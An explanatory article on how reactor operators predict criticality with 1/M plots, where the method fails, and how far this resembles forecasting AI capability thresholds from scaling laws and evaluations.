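# Can AI capability thresholds be predicted the way reactor operators predict criticality? The 1/M plot and its limits as a model

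## What is criticality, and what is being compared with it?

Criticality is the state in which a nuclear chain reaction just sustains itself, with each round of atomic splitting releasing only enough neutrons to cause an equal round after it. A power reactor running at a steady level is critical, and its operators have to bring it to that state from below at every startup. Even well short of criticality, the neutron level in the core depends on how far away the critical point is, so operators can take readings at several safe positions and work out where that point is before they reach it.

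AI developers face a roughly similar problem. They train increasingly powerful models, some of which may develop abilities dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and they would like to know this before such a model exists. Whether anything like the reactor method could help them depends on why it works in a reactor, so the physics comes first.

### Fission and the multiplication factor

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus after it absorbs a neutron. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Atomic and Nuclear Physics* gives a typical case, in which a uranium-235 nucleus splits into a caesium nucleus and a rubidium nucleus and releases three neutrons. Those neutrons can split further nuclei. Physicists call the neutrons from one round of fissions a generation, and the neutrons from the fissions they cause the next generation.

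Many neutrons never cause a fission. Some leak out of the core, and the coolant, the structure and the control rods (rods of neutron-absorbing material that operators move in and out) absorb others. The multiplication factor, k, is the size of one generation of neutrons relative to the last. It equals the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost to absorption and leakage in the generation before.

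The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993), a training handbook for reactor staff, includes an example that starts with 1,000 neutrons. A few early fissions raise the number to 1,040. Then 140 leak out while still moving fast, and the core captures another 180 as they slow down, which leaves 720. Of these slow neutrons, 100 leak out, materials other than fuel absorb 125, and the fuel absorbs the remaining 495. The fissions that follow release 1,000 new neutrons. The new generation is the same size as the first, so k = 1 and the reactor is critical.

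If the control rods captured ten more neutrons, the fuel would absorb 485 instead of 495 and the next generation would number about 980, giving a k of 0.98. A reactor is subcritical when k is below 1, and each generation is smaller than the one before; it is supercritical when k is above 1, and each generation is larger. Withdrawing a control rod raises k because it removes an absorber. Making a core larger also tends to raise k, because a smaller fraction of the neutrons leaks away.

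### Why the neutron level gives a warning

In a subcritical core, any single group of neutrons dies out. If 100 neutrons enter a core with k = 0.6, they produce 60 in the next generation, then 36, then 22, and after about ten generations none are left. But a shut-down core always contains some neutrons, because either the fuel itself or a device installed by the operators keeps supplying them independently of the chain reaction.

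In an example from the U.S. Department of Energy, a source adds 100 neutrons to a reactor core every generation, and each batch shrinks to 60% of its size from one generation to the next. The total is 160 neutrons in the second generation (100 + 60) and 196 in the third (100 + 60 + 36). It then rises through 218, 231 and 239 before settling at 250. Fission has multiplied the source by 2.5, even though the chain reaction cannot sustain itself.

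The general formula follows from adding up the surviving part of every batch. If the source supplies S neutrons per generation, the neutron level N approaches

N = S × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …)

The sum in brackets is the subcritical multiplication, M. Multiplying it by k gives k + k² + k³ + …, which is the same series without its first term. Hence M − kM = 1, and

M = 1/(1 − k)

This step holds only while k is below 1, because otherwise the later terms don't shrink towards zero. At k = 1 every term equals 1, so the total grows by S in each generation and the level never settles.

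With k = 0.6 the formula gives M = 2.5, as in the count above. With k = 0.986 it gives about 71.4. A source of 1,000 neutrons per second would therefore maintain a level of 2,500 in the first core and about 71,400 in the second. Both cores are subcritical, so the neutrons in either would die out if the operators removed the source, but while the source is in place, anyone with a neutron detector could immediately tell the cores apart.

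In practice operators seldom know how strong the source is. They also do not measure the neutron level directly: their instruments count neutrons that leak out of the core, in counts per second, and this count rate is proportional to the level inside. Neither gap in their knowledge is fatal. If the source stays the same between two readings, it cancels when one reading is divided by the other:

(second count rate)/(first count rate) = (1 − k₁)/(1 − k₂)

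So the count rate varies inversely with 1 − k, the remaining distance to criticality. Halve the distance and the count rate doubles.

Reactor engineers usually express that distance as reactivity, which is (k − 1)/k. It is negative below criticality, zero at criticality and positive above it. The values are small, so engineers often give them in pcm, or hundred-thousandths. In the handbook's example, a reactor at −1,000 pcm has a count rate of 42 per second. Operators withdraw control rods to add 500 pcm, which raises k from 0.9901 to 0.9950 and the count rate to 83. The count rate does not quite double because reactivity and 1 − k differ slightly.

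When a step doubles the count rate, the reactor has covered half of the remaining distance to criticality, and a second step worth the same reactivity, another 500 pcm in this example, would make it critical. Operators get this warning while the reactor is still safely subcritical, without knowing the source strength or having made this core critical before. They usually read the distance from a graph of the inverse count rate, which reaches zero at the critical point.

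All of this requires a neutron source strong enough for the instruments to detect. The U.S. Department of Energy warns that with too few neutrons to count, operators could withdraw the rods past the critical point without noticing. Power could then be rising uncontrollably by the time the first readings appeared.

### Delayed neutrons and the room above k = 1

Knowing where criticality lies is useful largely because a reactor can reach it without disaster. This is possible because a small group of neutrons appear late.

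Over 99% of fission neutrons are prompt neutrons, which emerge within about 10⁻¹³ seconds of the fission, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*. The rest are delayed neutrons, which appear only after a fission fragment, such as bromine-87, undergoes radioactive decay. In uranium-235 they make up about 0.65% of the total, and the delay averages 12.5 seconds.

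The small share of delayed neutrons determines how fast the whole reaction proceeds. A generation of prompt neutrons takes about 5 × 10⁻⁵ seconds, most of which the neutrons spend slowing down and travelling before they are absorbed. The U.S. Department of Energy gives an average generation time of 0.0813 seconds for prompt and delayed neutrons together, more than 1,600 times as long. By a rough calculation, if k were 1.001 and every neutron were prompt, the neutron population would go through 20,000 generations in one second and grow by a factor of several hundred million. With the longer average generation time, it would grow by a little more than 1% in that second.

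There are therefore two critical points. At k = 1, the reaction sustains itself only with the help of delayed neutrons. Engineers call this delayed criticality, and it is the usual meaning of "criticality". At a slightly higher k, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, which is called prompt criticality. A reactor reaches this point when its reactivity equals the fraction of neutrons that are delayed, an amount engineers call one dollar. For uranium-235, this is a reactivity of about 0.0065, or k of about 1.0065.

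Operators raise power in the space between the two. In one of the examples in *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, k is 1.0025 in a core with a delayed fraction of 0.0070, and power doubles about every 13 seconds. That leaves time to stop. A reactor that has gone prompt critical could see its power rise by several thousand percent in less than a second, and the handbook expects damage even in a reactor that merely comes close. (Nothing special happens to the neutrons at that exact point. The rise simply gets faster and faster as reactivity increases, and one dollar is a convenient place to mark the change of time scale.)

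This is why operators can reach k = 1 safely if they approach it slowly. When each step adds little reactivity, the step that crosses the critical point overshoots it by only a small fraction of a dollar, and delayed neutrons keep the rise in power slow. A large, sudden step could take the reactor past both critical and prompt critical at once.

The margin is also narrower in some cores than in others. About 0.2% of the neutrons from plutonium-239 fission are delayed, a smaller share than for uranium-235. In an ordinary water-cooled reactor with low-enriched fuel, the average delayed fraction can fall from 0.70% to 0.55% as the uranium burns and plutonium accumulates. Operators can't determine this margin from the steady count rates they measure on the way to criticality, so they have to know it from the physics of the fuel. Reactor operators can both predict the threshold and control the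 reactor just beyond it, but these are separate abilities.

### The AI side of the comparison

The comparison is older than the field of AI. In an article on whether machines can think, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) likened a mind to an atomic pile, as reactors were then called, and an idea to a neutron entering it from outside. He suggested that most minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He did not offer this as a convincing argument, and he gave no way to measure k for a mind. The closest modern parallel is research feedback, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Most of the thresholds that now concern developers involve no chain reaction and have to be described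 in other terms.

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers that developers set by training. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure changes the numbers to make later predictions more accurate. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites the report's finding that computing power has increased exponentially since 2012. Loss is the average error of the model's predictions on text.

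A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or some other measure, to compute, model size or the amount of data. A common form is

L = E + A/C^α

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and E, A and α are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. If α were 0.05, for instance, ten times the compute would take away about 11% of the rest. Having fitted the curve to small models, researchers can extend it to a larger one before paying to train it, and this is the practice that most resembles what reactor operators do.

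Post-training is everything developers do to a model after the text-prediction stage. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever earned a high score. The blog post *AI Safety* (2026) reproduces the second International AI Safety Report's finding that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques used after the initial training. A formula fitted only to the first stage may therefore leave out a growing part of what determines a model's abilities.

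Safety rules seldom concern a model's loss and usually concern what it can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or regulator has chosen as the point at which it requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached this level, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that it had. Both announcements cite evaluations of Astra itself, so the decisive evidence came from a model that might already have crossed the threshold, like readings from a reactor core that might already be critical.

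A forecast would have to come earlier, from weaker models, and that may be difficult. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the report's judgement that how and why models acquire new capabilities "is often difficult to predict, even for developers". A reactor operator can learn about k = 1 from a reading at k = 0.99 because a known formula connects the two and the neutrons being counted are part of the same process that will become self-sustaining. Whether developers can locate an AI threshold from measurements taken below it may depend on whether the threshold is an ability level that people have defined or a point, if there is one, at which AI research becomes self-sustaining.

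## How do operators predict criticality before they reach it?

Operators predict criticality by raising k in steps and comparing the count rates before and after each one. The comparison shows how quickly the core is approaching criticality, and from this they estimate how much further they can go before reaching it. They then take a step shorter than that estimate, count again and update the estimate.

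Operators withdraw control rods in an ordinary startup and add fuel assemblies when they fill an empty core. In reactors with boron, a neutron absorber, dissolved in the cooling water, they can also raise k by diluting the boron. The reference page *1/M Plot* lists all three methods. The arithmetic is the same for each, and simple enough for students to do by hand. Graduate students have carried out approach-to-criticality experiments at a Kyoto University facility since 1975, according to *Reactor Laboratory Experiments at Kyoto University Critical Assembly* (Pyeon, Chiba and colleagues, 2025).

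### Why operators plot the inverse

Operators can't easily tell from the count rate alone where the critical point lies. The rate climbs ever faster as k approaches 1, and the multiplication M becomes infinite at k = 1, so no particular reading marks criticality. A high count could come from a nearly critical core with a weak source or from a core far below criticality with a strong source.

The inverse is much easier to use. Since M = 1/(1 − k),

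1/M = 1 − k

1/M falls to zero at criticality. If every step raises k by the same amount, the points lie on a straight line, and operators can find the critical position by extending the line to zero with a ruler.

Without the source strength, operators can't calculate 1/M itself. Instead they take a reference count, CR₀, before the first step and divide it by each later count, CR:

CR₀/CR = (1 − k)/(1 − k₀)

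where k₀ is the multiplication factor at the time of the reference count. This ratio always starts at 1, whatever k₀ is. Dividing by 1 − k₀ changes only the vertical scale of the graph, so the curve still reaches zero at the same rod position.

For two readings, operators don't strictly need a graph. If the inverse keeps falling at the rate it fell during the last step, then

remaining distance = last step × (count rate before the step)/(rise in count rate)

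The reference count cancels because it appears in both 1/M values. If the count rate doubles, the remaining distance to criticality equals the last step, as in the previous section.

### One step at a time

The NRC, the U.S. nuclear regulator, sets out what it expects at the first startup of a power reactor in Regulatory Guide 1.68 (2013). The guide does not bind plants, and in 2023 the NRC decided that it needed revising. Under the guide, the detectors should register at least half a neutron count per second before the startup begins, with a signal more than twice the noise. Before loading fuel, staff should also have checked recently, typically within the last 8 or 12 hours, that the detectors respond to a neutron source.

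At half a count per second, a 100-second reading would give about 50 counts. Neutrons arrive at random, so a count of n typically varies by about the square root of n. Here that is about 7 counts either way, which could easily hide a real rise of 10%. Counting for longer reduces the problem, and the NRC wants the fuel-loading procedure to specify the counting time in advance.

With the instruments working, operators record the reference count and take the first step. They must then wait for the neutron level to climb to its new value.

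Operators wait longer for the neutron level to settle as k approaches 1. When a source starts feeding an empty core, the level after n generations falls short of its final value by a fraction kⁿ. It comes within 1% of that value in 10 generations at k = 0.6, about 460 at k = 0.99, and about 4,600 at k = 0.999. Near criticality, each batch of source neutrons dies out slowly, so many more batches overlap before the total stops growing. At the average generation time of 0.0813 seconds given earlier, 4,600 generations would take roughly six minutes.

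The neutron level usually settles within one or two minutes, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, but takes longer as the reactor approaches criticality. Operators who count too soon record too low a rate, which makes the critical point look further away than it is.

Once the neutron level has settled, operators take a count, divide the reference count by it and plot the result. They extend the line through the last two points to zero to predict where the reactor will go critical, and use that prediction to decide how far to move next.

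### A worked example

In an example from a U.S. Department of Energy handbook, operators withdraw control rods two inches at a time. The first three columns below give the handbook's figures. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to each reading and the one before it.

| Rod withdrawal (inches) | Count rate (per second) | Reference count ÷ count rate | Predicted critical position (inches) |
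|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | – |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.2 |

The first step raises the count rate by 5, from 50 to 55. The remaining distance is therefore 2 × 50/5, or 20 inches, which gives a predicted critical position of 22 inches. The next step raises the count rate by 12, from 55 to 67. The remaining distance is now 2 × 55/12, or about 9.2 inches, and the predicted position is 13.2 inches. Every later pair of readings gives nearly the same answer, and the handbook's graph gives a critical position of about 13 inches.

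So operators would have a good prediction with the rods at 4 inches, more than 9 inches short of criticality, when the count rate had risen by only about a third. But their first prediction would have been off by almost 9 inches.

The likely reason is that the first inches of a rod's travel have little effect. A rod has the most effect near the middle of the core, where there are many neutrons for it to absorb, and there are few at the bottom. In a separate example in the handbook, the first two inches of withdrawal add 10 pcm of reactivity, the next two add 20, and the two after that add 40. Here, the first two inches lower the inverse by 0.091, and each later two-inch step lowers it by about 0.16. A line through the first two points is therefore too shallow and reaches zero too late.

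An extrapolation that predicts the threshold too late is nonconservative. Operators who believed the 22-inch figure and went straight to 20 inches would have passed the critical position by almost 7 inches. A conservative extrapolation, which predicts the threshold too early, would only have delayed them.

### How far to move next

Because any single prediction may be nonconservative, operators move only part of the way to the predicted point, commonly no more than half of the remaining distance. In the handbook example, the prediction after the first step, at 2 inches, was that the rods had 20 more inches to go. Operators following the half-distance limit would have moved them 10 inches and stopped at 12 inches, a little over an inch short of criticality. From the count rate there, 500 per second, and the reading at 2 inches, they would have predicted a critical position of 13.2 inches,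 in line with the later rows of the table.

The half-distance rule works here even though the prediction was badly wrong. The true remaining distance was about 11 inches, but the predicted distance was 20, too high by a factor of about 1.8. Moving halfway is safe as long as this factor stays below 2. Moving two-thirds of the way is safe only if it stays below 1.5. Here, that larger move would have taken the rods to 15.3 inches, about two inches past criticality.

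Some reactor operators do use two-thirds. On 3 March 2020, staff at the Brazilian research reactor IPEN/MB-01 started up a new core for the first time. *Initial Criticality of the New Core with Plate-Type Fuel Elements* (Bitelli, Landim and colleagues, 2021) reports the counts from each step. Staff held two of the core's four control rods at 64.23% withdrawn and raised the other two together from zero. They used three detectors and made a separate prediction from each one's counts.

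The first step, to 10% withdrawn, produced the same kind of error as in the handbook. Applying the formula to the published counts gives predicted critical positions of about 95%, 105% and 115% for the three detectors, but the core became critical at about 65%. A prediction above 100% means that fully withdrawing these two rods would not make the reactor critical. Moving the rods two-thirds of the way from 10% to even the lowest predicted position would have put them at about 67%, slightly past the critical position.

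The staff avoided this by starting with fixed steps of 10%. After reaching 50%, they moved two-thirds of the predicted distance to criticality each time, using whichever of the three detectors predicted it earliest. Their next positions were 57%, 60.74% and 63.21%. The earliest prediction rose from about 61% to 62.6%, then 64.4%, and finally 65.08%. These predictions were all slightly conservative, probably because rods past the middle of the core have less effect with each further movement.

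The startup also showed why one detector isn't enough. At 20% withdrawal, one of the three detectors recorded 3,897 counts, more than it later recorded at 30%. Extrapolating from that reading would have put the critical position at about 30%, while the other two detectors gave 62% and 63%. Bitelli and colleagues attributed the reading to electronic noise, and the staff disregarded it. With only that detector, they would have had no immediate way to tell a faulty reading from a core that was much closer to criticality than expected.

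With the rods at 63.21%, data from the three detectors gave predictions of 65.09%, 65.18% and 65.08%. Under the procedure, agreement to within 1% was enough to stop extrapolating. Staff set one of the two moving rods at 65.12%, the average of the predictions, and raised the other past it until the reactor was slightly supercritical. When power reached about one watt, they lowered that rod to hold it steady. The two rods ended at 65.12% and 65.20%.

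### Rules for counting and stopping

Regulators tend to specify the conditions for taking a step more precisely than the size of the step. In its guide, the NRC asks plants to decide how much fuel to add at a time but sets no general figure. It does recommend a loading order in which each additional fuel element contributes less reactivity as the core fills up, which makes later steps smaller in terms of reactivity.

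Under the guide, at least two low-level neutron detectors should normally be working in a pressurized-water reactor, and at least three in a boiling-water reactor, whenever staff do anything during fuel loading that could affect reactivity. (These are the two main types of water-cooled power reactor; in the second, water boils in the core.) At least one detector should give a sound or an alarm in the control room.

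Plants should also write down in advance how they expect the neutron level to respond as they load fuel, and when they will stop loading. The NRC's examples of reasons to stop include multiplication that differs from what staff expected, a detector failure, a breakdown in communication between the control room and the people loading fuel, and a failure of the emergency boron injection system. Plants should also specify what staff must do, or whose approval they need, before they resume. An unexplained reading is therefore a reason to stop loading even if the plot suggests that criticality is still far off.

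During the approach to criticality, the NRC recommends that the reactor period, the time power takes to grow by a factor of about 2.718, be no shorter than about 30 seconds. At that limit, power doubles roughly every 21 seconds. Automatic shutdown should be set to its lowest trigger level, between about 5% and 20% of full power, so that power has less time to rise if the prediction is wrong.

Automatic protection matters even more in critical experiments, in which researchers assemble nuclear material at or near criticality to study how neutrons behave. The American Nuclear Society's *Conduct of Critical Experiments* (2000) explains that researchers often can't work out the exact control settings beforehand, because finding them is the purpose of the experiment. The society accepts a higher chance of an accidental power surge than it would in a power reactor, because these assemblies hold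 little radioactive waste or stored energy and staff operate them remotely, behind shielding.

The American Nuclear Society's standard also requires protection that does not depend on the prediction. Each assembly needs at least two automatic safety devices, each able to shut it down alone. *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-1-2000 (R2024)* (May 2026) confirmed that each device must leave the assembly subcritical by at least one dollar, the amount of reactivity that separates ordinary from prompt criticality. The devices must remove reactivity faster than any planned operation can add it, and they must work independently of the ordinary controls. At least two radiation detectors must each be able to trigger a shutdown, and a loss of power to any safety device must also shut the assembly down.

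### Checking the plot against a calculation

Before they withdraw any rods, operators of a working reactor also calculate the estimated critical position, which is the rod position at which they expect the reactor to become critical. The handbook module *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* describes the calculation. Operators start with what they know about the core before it shut down and add up everything that has changed its reactivity since then, including changes in temperature and pressure, the fuel used, and the build-up or decay of neutron-absorbing fission products such as xenon and samarium. For a given set of conditions and the normal order of rod withdrawal, only one rod position makes the reactor critical.

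Suppose, in a simplified case, that a reactor was last critical with a rod 6 inches out. In the handbook's table of rod effects, the first 6 inches of withdrawal are worth 70 pcm. Since then, xenon has removed 100 pcm of reactivity and cooling has added 40, for a net loss of 60 pcm. The operators need to withdraw the rod until it is worth 130 pcm, which the table gives as 8 inches. If xenon had instead removed 300 pcm, they would need 330 pcm from a rod worth only 260 when fully withdrawn, and the reactor could not become critical. Xenon can build up enough to cause this in the first hours after a shutdown, and the handbook advises operators not to attempt a startup in those circumstances.

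The estimate and the live plot rely on different information. An operator can calculate the estimate from records and a model of the core without taking any counts during the startup, but errors in either will make it wrong. The plot requires reliable counts and reasonably regular steps, but no knowledge of the core's history. If the reactor becomes critical far from the estimated position, according to the handbook, that is a sign the core is not performing as designed. The NRC also wants a predicted critical position for a reactor's first startup so that staff can notice and investigate any anomaly.

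A new core has no earlier critical position to start from, so its designers calculate one from the materials and layout. At IPEN/MB-01, a computer simulation of the neutrons predicted that the core would be critical with all four rods 64.23% withdrawn, so the staff had fixed two of the rods there. After the startup, they moved all four to roughly the same height and found that the core was critical at 64.67%. The difference was less than 3 millimetres on rods that move through 615 millimetres of active core.

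## When does a 1/M plot give the wrong answer?

A 1/M plot gives exactly the right answer if the count rate depends only on k and every step raises k by the same amount. Real cores never quite meet these conditions, so the plot is usually a curve. This is usually a minor problem, because the curve still reaches zero at the critical point and predictions improve as operators get closer to it. Worse errors occur when detectors fail, the core changes in a way the graph doesn't show, or staff miscalculate or skip the measurements. Taking more steps does not reliably correct these errors.

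The accident record suggests that these other errors caused most of the harm. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 38 accidents in reactors and critical experiments. It attributes none of them to the shape of a 1/M curve, although for a few it gives little explanation of why the core became critical sooner than staff expected.

### Where the source neutrons start

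The formula M = 1/(1 − k) assumes that source neutrons are as effective at starting fission chains as the neutrons that fission produces. In a real core, their effectiveness depends on where they start. A neutron released at the centre has fuel all around it, while one released near the edge may leak out before it reaches any. The same source therefore raises the neutron level more from the middle of the core than from the edge.

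Physicists at Los Alamos, the U.S. weapons laboratory, express this difference as a factor called g*. They compare the real source with an imaginary one, whose neutrons have the same positions, energies and directions as the fission neutrons in the steady pattern that the chain reaction settles into. For the imaginary source, M is exactly 1/(1 − k). The factor g* is the real source's multiplication divided by the imaginary one's, so a value above 1 means that the real source is unusually effective. A summary that the laboratory published in 2000, *Fundamental-mode sources in approach to critical experiments*, gives the corrected relation:

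1/M = (1 − k)/g*

If g* stays the same throughout the approach, it cancels as the source strength does, and a plot of 1/M against k is a straight line, but the line bends if g* changes. The table shows what happens when operators extend a straight line through readings at k = 0.90 and k = 0.95.

| g* at k = 0.90 | g* at k = 0.95 | 1/M at k = 0.90 | 1/M at k = 0.95 | Predicted k at criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
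| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.0625 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.100 | 0.0417 | 0.99 |

In the middle row, 1/M falls by 0.0375 while k rises by 0.05. At that rate, k would have to rise by another 0.083 before 1/M reached zero. The true distance is only 0.05, so the prediction is nonconservative. An operator who trusted it would expect criticality at a k of 1.03, far above the value of about 1.0065 at which a uranium-235 core becomes prompt critical. Moving half the predicted distance would still be safe, bringing k to about 0.992, but moving two-thirds would bring it to about 1.0056, which is supercritical and most of the way to prompt critical.

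The half-distance limit stops being safe if g* falls by a quarter during a step that halves the true distance to criticality. If g* is multiplied by r during such a step, the count rate rises by a factor of 2r instead of 2, and the predicted remaining distance is 1/(2r − 1) times the true one. With r = 0.8, as in the table, the prediction is too long by a factor of 1.67. At r = 0.75 the factor reaches 2, so a further step of half the predicted distance would reach criticality. If g* fell by half, the count rate would not rise at all, and the operators would have no sign that they had moved closer.

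These errors usually shrink as the reactor approaches criticality. The top of the fraction is zero at k = 1 whatever the value of g*, so a change in g* bends the curve but doesn't move the point where it reaches zero. g* also tends to change less over smaller steps. If the next step in the example took k from 0.95 to 0.975 and g* fell from 0.80 to 0.76, the predicted critical point would be k = 1.003.

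The shape of the curve shows the kind of error. A curve that falls steeply and then flattens is conservative, according to *Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments*, the conference version of the Los Alamos work. One that starts shallow and gets steeper is nonconservative, as in the handbook's rod example. The conference paper also gives one reason g* can change as operators add fuel. Nuclear fuel emits some neutrons by spontaneous fission, so each added piece is also a small new source, and equal pieces in different places have different effects on the multiplication.

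Calculations in *Anomalies of Nuclear Criticality* (Clayton, 2010) show how far g* can be from 1. They cover spheres of uranium-233 and water with a small neutron source at the centre. At k = 0.98 the simple formula gives M = 50, but the calculated values run from 75.5 in the most concentrated mixture to 100.1 in the most dilute, which makes g* about 1.5 and 2.0. Anyone who used the simple formula to work out k from a multiplication of 100 would get 0.99, and would think the sphere was half as far from criticality as it was.

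The same figures show that it is hard to guess which way the curve will bend, even when the type of source and its position stay the same. Between k = 0.98 and k = 0.99, g* in the most dilute mixture rises from about 2.0 to 2.4. A line through the two 1/M points predicts criticality at a k of about 0.997, which is slightly too early. In the most concentrated mixture, g* falls from 1.51 to 1.47 and the line predicts criticality at about 1.0006, which is slightly too late.

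Physicists could correct the plot if they could calculate g* accurately for every step. When Los Alamos compared measurement and calculation on a test core in Japan, the two differed by 30%. The laboratory suspected the nuclear data, which may have been poorly suited to the energies of that core's neutrons. A fixed error of 30% would be harmless because it would cancel like any other constant. But operators would need to know whether the error changes as k rises, and they can't learn that from a comparison on one core. For most purposes, the practical remedies are to keep the source in one place and take small steps.

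### Half the fuel is not half the distance

Operators plot 1/M against the amount of fuel or the rod position rather than k, which adds another source of curvature even when g* is constant.

Clayton warns that there is no general relation between k and the fraction of the critical mass in place, except at criticality. For bare spheres of uranium-235 and water, half of the critical volume can give a k from about 0.75 to about 0.96, depending on the concentration. A loader who knew only that fraction could not tell whether a change that added 0.05 to k would make the sphere supercritical, as it would at 0.96, or leave it far below criticality, as it would at 0.75.

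A neutron counter would distinguish the two spheres at once, because by the simple formula M would be 4 in the first and 25 in the second. A straight line from the empty-vessel reading through the half-full reading would predict criticality at 67% of the true critical volume in the first sphere and 52% in the second. Both predictions are much too early, because as a sphere grows, each extra litre does less to reduce leakage. An early prediction delays the work but does not make it less safe. The NRC recommends a loading order that keeps the curve's predictions early.

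A harder problem arises when k does not rise steadily along the chosen path. Clayton describes mixtures of plutonium and water that have as many as three critical concentrations in a vessel of fixed size. Adding plutonium to such a vessel could take the mixture from subcritical to supercritical, back to subcritical, and then to supercritical again. A line drawn from readings in one subcritical range gives no information about what happens after k next changes direction.

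Staff at Aberdeen Proving Ground, a U.S. Army site in Maryland, ran into this type of problem in September 1968 while testing a reactor designed to produce short bursts of neutrons when a rod moved quickly into the core. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, nobody had noticed that reactivity peaked before the rod reached its final position. In earlier tests the rod had apparently reached that position before a stray neutron started the reaction, but this time the reaction started sooner. The staff had planned for a burst at 8 cents above prompt critical (a cent is a hundredth of a dollar of reactivity) and got one at about 18 cents, which released 3.6 times the expected energy and heated the inside of the core to its melting point. Readings with the rod fully out and fully in would not have revealed the peak between them.

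### What the detectors can see

The count rate also depends on where the detectors are. In a power reactor they usually sit outside the core, where they mostly pick up neutrons from the nearest fuel. *Subcritical reactivity measurement method*, a patent application by Chao, Hill and colleagues (2004), describes the signal as a weighted sum over the whole core, in which each fuel assembly's neutrons count according to the fraction that reaches the detector. The inverse count rate would fall in a straight line if the core were a single point. Because it is not, Chao and colleagues write, the plot is almost always curved, and the conditions for criticality are hard to read from it.

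Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 4 units to neutrons from the near half of a core and 1 unit to those from the far half. If both halves hold the same number of neutrons, its average sensitivity is 2.5 units. Operators then withdraw rods on the far side, which halves the distance to criticality but also shifts neutrons away from the detector, leaving 40% of them in the near half. The average sensitivity drops to 2.2 units, so the count rate rises by a factor of 1.76 instead of 2, and the predicted remaining distance is 1.3 times the true one. If the neutrons had shifted towards the detector by the same amount, the prediction would have been about 0.8 times the true distance. A change in sensitivity looks the same on the graph as a change in g*.

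Placing detectors on different sides of the core helps, because a shift away from one detector is likely to be towards another. This is a good reason to act on the earliest prediction, as the staff in Brazil did.

Chao and colleagues propose calculating and removing the distortion. For each rod position, a computer model estimates how many neutrons from each fuel assembly reach the detector, which gives the average sensitivity. The model also calculates k with and without the fixed neutron source, and comparing the two values serves much the same purpose as g*. Multiplying each inverse count rate by the resulting correction factor should put the points on a straight line, which operators can then extend to zero. The inventors claim the method works even at a k of about 0.92.

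This is a vendor's claim in a patent application, which includes no measurements to support it. Also, if operators correct the plot with the same model that produced the estimated critical position, an error in the model could affect both, and the plot would no longer be an independent check on that position.

Faulty readings are more dangerous than distorted ones. On 15 October 1958, experimenters at the Boris Kidrich Institute in Vinca, Yugoslavia, were irradiating metal foils in an assembly of natural uranium rods. They were adding heavy water in steps to raise the neutron level as high as possible without reaching criticality. After the last step, the readings from two of their three detectors rose and levelled off as before. The third detector behaved erratically, so they disconnected it. Some minutes later, one of them smelled ozone and realised that the assembly was supercritical.

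The two steady detectors had saturated, so they stayed at their highest possible reading while the power continued to climb. All six people present received large doses of radiation, and one of them died. McLaughlin and colleagues' account does not show that the third detector was right, but the two that agreed were certainly wrong. The staff in Brazil were correct to disregard the detector that disagreed with the others, but the same decision at Vinca left the experimenters with two useless instruments that appeared to confirm each other. A saturated detector gives the same level signal that operators expect from a subcritical core that has settled, so operators need to know the range of their instruments and check that they are still within it.

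A detector's reading can even fall while power is rising. This happened in November 1958 at a prototype aircraft-engine reactor in Idaho, because a circuit that staff had added to reduce electrical noise was lowering the detector's voltage. The automatic control system responded to the falling signal by withdrawing the rods further, and every fuel element melted to some extent.

Good instruments can also give misleading readings if operators do not wait for the readings to settle. At the Hanford site in Washington State in November 1951, experimenters were approaching criticality with a sphere of plutonium solution. They withdrew a safety rod in quick steps, with too little time between them for the neutron level to settle. McLaughlin and colleagues cite data suggesting that the rod was adding about $4.70 of reactivity per second. At that rate, a core goes from critical to prompt critical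 in about a fifth of a second, so the operators could not respond to the readings once the sphere was critical.

### Changes that are not on the graph

A plot of 1/M against rod position is a guide to the effect of moving the rods if everything else stays the same. If something else is also changing k, the plot can't separate the two effects.

The NRC's *Unplanned Return to Criticality During Reactor Shutdown* (1992) describes three cases from the previous year in which cooling water got colder and added reactivity while operators were inserting control rods to make the reactor subcritical. Colder water adds reactivity in these reactors mainly because it is denser and slows neutrons more effectively. The water cooled because each reactor was losing heat to its steam system faster than the fuel could replace it.

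At Monticello, in Minnesota, the reactor had only just restarted after refuelling, so its fuel contained few of the fission products that keep a core warm after shutdown. The reactor stayed subcritical as long as the operator kept inserting rods. When he stopped to review plant conditions, the water went on cooling and the reactor became critical again. Power rose until the reactor shut down automatically. Operators at Big Rock Point, in Michigan, paused during a change of shift and took about two minutes to notice that their reactor was critical again.

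The third reactor, Grand Gulf in Mississippi, also returned to criticality while operators were testing its neutron detectors. The shift supervisor had expected this and warned the operators, but he chose not to insert more rods because that would have disturbed the test. Power grew slowly, doubling every few minutes, and the operators kept it under control. The NRC still objected that staff had accepted a return to criticality without a procedure or approval from management, which left no opportunity to plan for problems.

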